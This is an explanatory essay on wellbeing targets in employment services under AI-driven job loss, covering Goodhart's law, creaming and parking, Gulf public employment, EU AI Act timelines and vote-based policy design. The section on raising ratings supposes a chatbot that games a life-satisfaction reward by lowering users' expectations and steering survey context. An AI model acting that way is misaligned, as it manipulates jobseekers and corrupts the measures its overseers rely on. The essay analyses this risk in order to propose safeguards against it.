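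The answers at registration are too noisy to justify refusing anyone help, but an adviser can use them to decide whom to call. If a woman says she wants to work and that nobody relies on her for anything, the adviser could offer her a regular activity straight away, even if the model predicts she will find a job within four months.

The survey after a year has to include people who have left the jobseeker register. A count of days out of work stops on the first day of a new job, even if the person leaves that job after two weeks. Some people also leave the register because they have given up looking for work, and a survey of current jobseekers would miss them.

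Follow-up alone can't show what the help achieved, because the people who received it already differed from those who didn't. An office with 100 places could fill 80 by its usual rule and the last 20 by lottery among the next 40 people in line. These 40 have similar claims to a place, so choosing among them by lottery is hardly less fair than choosing by small differences in a noisy score. One office's 20 winners and 20 losers are too few to compare, but 13 offices together would have 260 of each, enough to detect a half-point difference in life satisfaction a year later.

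## How a wellbeing target can go wrong, and the safeguards

An employment office that surveys people a year after they register can learn whether its help improved their lives. If its budget depends on the results, its staff also have a reason to improve the results without helping people more. People usually state this problem, known as Goodhart's law, as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original observation, from 1975, was that statistical patterns tend to collapse once a government uses them for control.

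### Goodhart's law in employment services

From 1983 to 2000, the United States funded training for disadvantaged workers under the Job Training Partnership Act. Local agencies earned bonuses partly for the share of trainees who had a job on the day they left the programme, and the agencies had some freedom to choose that day. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, 2004) found that agencies kept jobless trainees enrolled after their training ended and timed their exits to suit the yearly target, and estimated that this manipulation made the training less effective.

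Providers can also choose clients who hardly need their help, for example by taking someone with recent work experience over someone who has been out of work for five years.

| | Finds work without help | Finds work with help | Adviser's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent experience | 70% | 75% | 5 hours |
| Five years out of work | 10% | 25% | 40 hours |

Help raises the second client's chances of finding work by three times as much as the first client's. But a provider that earns a fee for each client in work can expect 0.75 fees from the first client and 0.25 from the second, so it would rather enrol the first, which is called creaming. If it has to accept both, an hour of help adds one percentage point to the chance of a fee from the first client and less than 0.4 points to the chance of one from the second. The provider then does as little as possible for the second client, which is called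 parking.

Britain's Work Programme, which ran from 2011 to 2017, tried to stop providers from favouring easy cases ("creaming") and neglecting hard ones ("parking"). It paid them more for harder cases, from about £3,800 for some young jobseekers to about £13,700 for some people who had long received sickness benefits. *Support for All in the UK Work Programme?* (Rees, Whitworth and Carter, 2014) found that creaming and parking continued. The payment groups depended mostly on which benefit a person received, and every group contained both easy and hard cases.

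Paying for life satisfaction instead of jobs would change which clients are profitable. A provider that earned a fee for high ratings would enrol cheerful people. One that earned a fee for improvement would do better to enrol people in a bad week. If average satisfaction is 7 and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.6, someone who gives a 3 today will on average give

$$7 + 0.6 \times (3 - 7) = 4.6$$

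two weeks later. The provider would record a gain of 1.6 points for doing nothing. If officials assumed that the gain lasted a year, the UK Treasury's rate would value it at £20,800.

Software can produce the same illusion even when no staff are dishonest. Suppose a system compares 100 equally good courses using ratings from 50 participants in each. If the standard deviation between people is 2 points, each course's average has a standard error of about 0.28. The highest of the 100 averages will typically be about 0.7 points above the true value by chance. The system would recommend that course to everyone and forecast a gain that would not occur.

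Measuring again, on different people, fixes both problems. Results from a new group of participants would show that the winning course is ordinary. A comparison group drawn by lottery would show that people in a bad week recover without the provider. But the lottery only works if the provider can't choose who enters it, and it takes hundreds of people and about a year to produce a result. A system that updates its recommendations every night will be acting on unverified results for most of that time.

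### Raising the rating without improving the life

When the claims handler rates her life, she compares it with some standard. A simple way to write this is

$$r = c + k(x - s),$$

where $r$ is her rating, $x$ is how good her circumstances are, $s$ is the standard she judges them by, and $c$ and $k$ are constants. A system can raise $r$ by improving $x$, for example by paying for a course. It can also lower $s$. A chatbot that talks to her every day could do that at almost no cost, by mentioning how few people enjoy their jobs or how much worse her former colleagues are doing. If its training rewards only $r$, it will tend towards whichever method works best, even though nobody asked it to lower her hopes.

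Chatbots can change what people report about themselves. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults and found that symptoms of depression fell considerably more in those given a therapy chatbot for four weeks than in those on a waiting list. That drop may well reflect a real improvement in their lives. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who chose to use a chatbot more ended up lonelier, although lonely people may use it more. Neither trial involved a chatbot trained to raise life satisfaction, so it is unknown how far such a system could shift people's ratings of their lives.

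The questions people answer first may be enough to change how they rate their lives. Angus Deaton, in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012), found that Americans who had just answered questions about politics rated their lives lower, by much more than the effect of the crisis. A chatbot that runs the survey could choose a pleasant topic to discuss first.

Lowering one's standards can sometimes help. A former footballer with a ruined knee is better off if he stops comparing his life with the one he had planned. Amartya Sen worried about people who are content because deprivation has taught them to expect little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster tried to separate the two cases. For Elster, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it changes without the person noticing, because an option has disappeared, and not if she deliberately changes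 what she wants after thinking about it. As a test, he suggested that a preference that adapted to the loss of an option will tend to reverse when the option returns, whereas one based on experience of both alternatives will not.

Suppose that after six months with the chatbot, the claims handler's rating has risen from 6 to 7 and she says she no longer wants a job. The employment office can test this by offering her one. If she takes it gladly, the higher rating was a poor guide to what she had lost. If she refuses, the evidence is weaker, because she may have found a life she prefers or may have given up so completely that the offer no longer tempts her.

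Routine data can also reveal the problem. A rise in ratings is suspicious if people have no more company than before and nobody new relies on them. Surveys can ask people to rate a fictional person's life alongside their own. If the claims handler gave that fictional life a 5 last year and gives it a 6 now, her standards have probably fallen. Equivalent income helps less here than it does with ordinary adaptation, because a persuasive chatbot could change what she wants as well as what she expects.

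One safeguard is to have a statistics office run the survey and to ensure that the chatbot never learns a user's answers or earns a reward for them. This prevents the chatbot from wording or timing the questions to get higher ratings. But six months of conversation with the chatbot could still influence what a user tells the statistics office. The service would therefore also need a comparison group, chosen by lottery, that gets a human adviser or the same information on paper. If chatbot users report higher satisfaction than this group but are no more likely to have joined, started or finished anything, the service should look at what the chatbot has been telling them.

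### Public jobs in the Gulf

Employment is much harder to inflate through persuasion than life satisfaction, which makes it an attractive target. The Gulf states have come closest to targeting it. Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 most of them employed over 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent.

Public-sector workers in Arab countries tend to be more satisfied than others, perhaps because of their pay and security. *Public Sector Work and Happiness* notes that researchers in general have found this link but haven't established why it exists. *The Subjective Wellbeing of Emirati Youth* found that unemployed young people were lonelier and more depressed, yet enjoyed life more than those who combined a job with studies.

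Kuwait shows the long-run cost of such a policy. According to the IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), about 80 per cent of employed Kuwaitis work for the government. They earn 40 to 60 per cent more than they would in comparable private jobs, and they work shorter hours. Their pay was over 31 per cent of GDP in the 2024/25 budget year and could reach 45 per cent by 2050 if hiring continues at the current pace. Private companies have to match the government's terms to attract citizens, and the wage bill has crowded out public investment.

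Many Kuwaitis wait for public-sector jobs. The Arab Times' *Over 12,000 Kuwaitis are looking for employment* (2025) reports that 6,863 unemployed citizens were registered for public posts in mid-2025, 2,582 of them for a year or more. None of the 5,300 registered for private-sector work had been there longer than five months. The two registers may have different rules, and people may move between them, but the gap is large. The World Bank cites an estimate that youth unemployment is 15.1 per cent, nearly seven times the overall rate.

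Saudi Arabia had a similar problem in the 2010s. *Understanding Saudi Private Sector Employment And Unemployment* (Hani and Lopesciolo, 2021) describes how the country recruited millions of foreign workers while about 12 per cent of its own workforce had no job. In a 2015 survey, 78 per cent of unemployed Saudis preferred the public sector, where men earned about twice as much as in private companies.

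The government responded in 2011 with quotas for the share of Saudis on each company's staff. The share of private-sector jobs held by Saudis rose from 11 to 19 per cent by 2017. But a company with 10 Saudis among 100 staff can reach 20 per cent either by hiring 13 more Saudis or by dismissing 50 foreigners. It can also close instead of meeting the quota. In the sixteen months after the quotas began, the company closure rate rose from 19 to 28 per cent, which Hani and Lopesciolo equate to nearly a million lost jobs.

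Citizens also depend on whoever provides the jobs. When Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities after oil prices fell in the 2010s, people protested, and Chan and colleagues recount that the authorities frequently responded by restricting civic space. The money for jobs and subsidies is also vulnerable to shocks. In February 2026 the IMF expected Kuwait's economy to grow by 3.8 per cent that year, but after the regional conflict escalated, the World Bank forecast a contraction of 6.4 per cent. A country that paid displaced workers out of taxes on a few AI companies could be just as vulnerable.

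People wait for public posts mostly because of the pay, and a government can avoid this by paying less for guaranteed jobs than ordinary jobs pay, as Gramatneusiedl did. However, a job that pays the minimum brings less standing. Waiting matters less if AI has removed most ordinary jobs, since people who wait are then giving up very little. Dependence is harder to reduce. Putting the guarantee in law and funding it from several taxes would help, but people with no other way to earn a living have little bargaining power whatever the law provides.

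Another warning sign is work that nobody would miss. Employment figures would be the same whether or not anyone missed it, so an inspector could ask the people a guaranteed job is supposed to serve, such as the tenants of a renovated building, whether they noticed when the job was vacant.

### Deciding that people need purpose

Suppose a man who used to drive a lorry now fishes alone all day, sees nobody and rates his life at 9. He would score badly on at least two of the five latent benefits, social contact and shared purpose. A system that tried to raise those scores would be correcting someone who is living as he likes.

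John Stuart Mill made the classic liberal objection in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to do anything. Mill thought that individuals usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, and that a society learns how to live by letting people try different ways. Both points are even stronger when AI displaces workers, because almost all the evidence on what people need comes from societies organised around jobs. A planner that enforced conclusions from that evidence could prevent people from discovering how to live well without a job. A company has an even weaker claim than a state to make these decisions, because nobody elected it. If it also sells the AI that replaced lorry drivers, it benefits when those drivers are occupied and quiet.

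The usual reply is that offering something is different from imposing it. A government that funds workshops, choirs and guaranteed jobs helps the people who want them and leaves the fisherman alone. Chan and colleagues recommend a portfolio of options for this reason. The lower wellbeing of people forced to retire suggests that compulsion may also be harmful in itself.

The reply is right, but an offer can still put pressure on people. If a guaranteed job costs the state 1,700 euros a month and anyone who refuses it receives 900, the state spends 800 euros a month less on the fisherman because he doesn't share its opinion about purpose. A fair offer would cost the state about the same whichever option a person picks. Officials might also come to see anyone who turns down a job as undeserving. And a popular job guarantee might strengthen the expectation that everyone works, which would make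 life harder for people who stay at home even if nobody cuts their payments.

One way to find out whether people accept an offer freely is to reduce the penalty for refusing and count how many still accept. If nearly everyone leaves a workshop when attendance no longer affects their benefits, most of them were attending only to keep those benefits. The difficult cases are people who refuse because they are depressed. Repeating the offer every few months and letting them try a job for a few weeks while keeping their cash benefits would help some of them. A liberal has to accept that others would keep refusing something that would have done them good.

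### What measuring wellbeing would reveal

Income data already exist, but a system would also need a source of data on mood, social contact and routine. To track these continuously, it could prompt people on their phones several times a day, read their location and call records, and infer their mood from a camera or from what they write. Language models can already infer emotions from a user's messages, with caveats, according to The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*. A chatbot that advises jobseekers would therefore have much of this information without collecting anything extra. Call records would also expose information about jobseekers' friends and relatives, who never agreed to take part.

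Such data would also soon become less accurate. People who believe that a low score will get them a place on a course and a high score will cut their benefits have good reason to seem miserable, while those who fear that officials will consider them unfit for work have reason to seem cheerful.

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use webcams to track whether staff are content, even to improve their wellbeing. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythms, so it doesn't cover software that infers mood from the words of an email. The ban also doesn't protect people who seek advice at an employment office, because the office is not their workplace. Using emotion recognition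 on them would probably count as high-risk, so it would be legal but subject to strict requirements.

The high-risk list also covers AI used to recruit and manage workers, and AI that public authorities use to decide who may receive essential benefits and services. Many profiling tools and some job recommenders would probably be on it. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

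| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in employment and essential public benefits | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the postponement. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for the whole list, and the National Law Review names employment among the areas affected. The original bans remain in force, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Until December 2027, then, a profiling tool in an employment office must comply with data protection and general equality law, but not with the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

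A planner needs far less data than a phone could supply. To compare two programmes, it needs only group averages, which a yearly survey of a few hundred volunteers can provide. If a statistics office collects the answers on a 0-to-10 scale and releases only the average for each group of 250, one person's answer can change the published figure by at most 10/250, or 0.04 points. The office could hide that small effect by adding a random error of similar size, and a half-point difference between programmes would still be visible.

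An adviser deciding whom to call needs individual answers rather than averages, so these should be collected separately from the data used for statistics. A jobseeker who wants help with loneliness can tell her adviser about it, but she doesn't have to. Her answers to the statistics office should never reach the adviser, the benefits department or the software that ranks her. The drawback is that nobody can check one set of answers against the other.

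### Choosing the weights by vote

Someone still has to decide how many euros a point of life satisfaction is worth, or how much extra weight the worst-off should get. An engineer at the company that builds the planner has no special right to make these choices. In work at DeepMind, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead had an AI system look for the rule that most people would vote for, as described in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*.

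The test used a game for four players. In each of ten rounds, every player received some coins and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent. A rule then divided the fund among the players. In most versions one player got 10 coins a round and the other three got fewer, such as 4 each.

Koster and colleagues started with three known rules for dividing the fund. The strict egalitarian rule splits it equally. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin a player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the share of their own coins they put in, so someone who gives 4 out of 4 gets twice as much as someone who gives 5 out of 10.

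| Rule | Rich player's payout | Each poorer player's payout | Rich player's total | Rich player's total if she puts in nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

As the last two columns show, the rich player does better under both egalitarian rules by keeping her coins, which leaves less for everyone. Under the libertarian rule she contributes, but the inequality persists.

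To search for a better rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to play and vote as people had done in earlier games. A second system then tried rules on these virtual players and learned which won the most votes. The researchers tested the result on real people, added the new data and repeated the process.

The rule it arrived at resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. New groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a final round with real money. Each vote raised the chosen rule's chance of being used by the same amount, so nobody could gain by voting tactically.

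| Rival | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on perfectly rational players | 57.2% |
| People trained to divide the fund, at £2 per vote won | 63.3% |

In the most unequal games, where the poorer players got 2 or 4 coins and the rich player got 10, the AI's rule did not beat the liberal egalitarian rule. It won 47.4 per cent, statistically a tie. Its result against a rule trained on rational players is useful for anyone who relies on simulated workers. That rule paid mostly the three poorer players, because they could outvote the rich one. Real rich players stopped contributing, and the poorer majority ended up with less.

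Voting on a rule after living under it is a much better way to learn people's priorities than asking them about imaginary lives. But the result depends on who is in the majority. In the game the disadvantaged always outnumbered the advantaged, whereas in the early years of displacement they would be the minority. If 5 per cent of voters have lost their jobs to AI, the other 95 per cent could vote for cheaper services and a low weight on what the 5 per cent have lost. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the majority could tyrannise the minority, and suggest building protection for minorities into the objective, as constitutions do. One such protection would be a floor that the vote cannot lower. They also stress that they are proposing a way to design policies, not an "AI government".

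Citizens can't try two welfare systems for ten years each before voting, and the players risked a few pounds, not their livelihoods. Trials in different towns could give voters some experience to judge by. Voters should also be able to understand what they are voting for. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (2024) describes a later experiment in which Koster and other researchers trained an AI to share out a resource that players could use up. After studying the AI's policy, they wrote a simpler version that people could understand. It worked about as well, and players liked it more.

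### Appeals and a checklist

A person whom the system has misjudged needs someone to change the decision. Votes and surveys don't provide that, and a formal right to human review doesn't guarantee it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that staff in employment offices changed the category a profiling tool gave a jobseeker in fewer than one case in a hundred, although they had the power to do so. They were short of time, and some feared having to justify themselves to a supervisor. A service should therefore publish how many people appeal and how many succeed. A success rate near zero could mean that the tool is nearly always right, but it more likely means that reviewers aren't properly checking its decisions.

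| Safeguard | How to set it up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys the system can't influence | A statistics office picks the people, the questions and the dates, and releases only group averages | Months of contact with the system may have changed people's standards |
| Floors | The legislature sets minimums for income and latent benefits, and no vote on weights can lower them | A provider may lift people just over the line and stop |
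| Delayed outcomes | Payments and retraining of the model depend on results after a year or more, compared with a group drawn by lottery | Harm continues until the results arrive, so serious complaints need a faster route |
| Appeal to a person | A reviewer with the time and authority to overrule the system, who doesn't answer to the manager whose target is at stake | People who are exhausted or ashamed may never appeal |
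| Published weights | The weights appear in plain language, with an example of a decision they would change, and expire unless renewed | Providers can read them too, and learn what pays |
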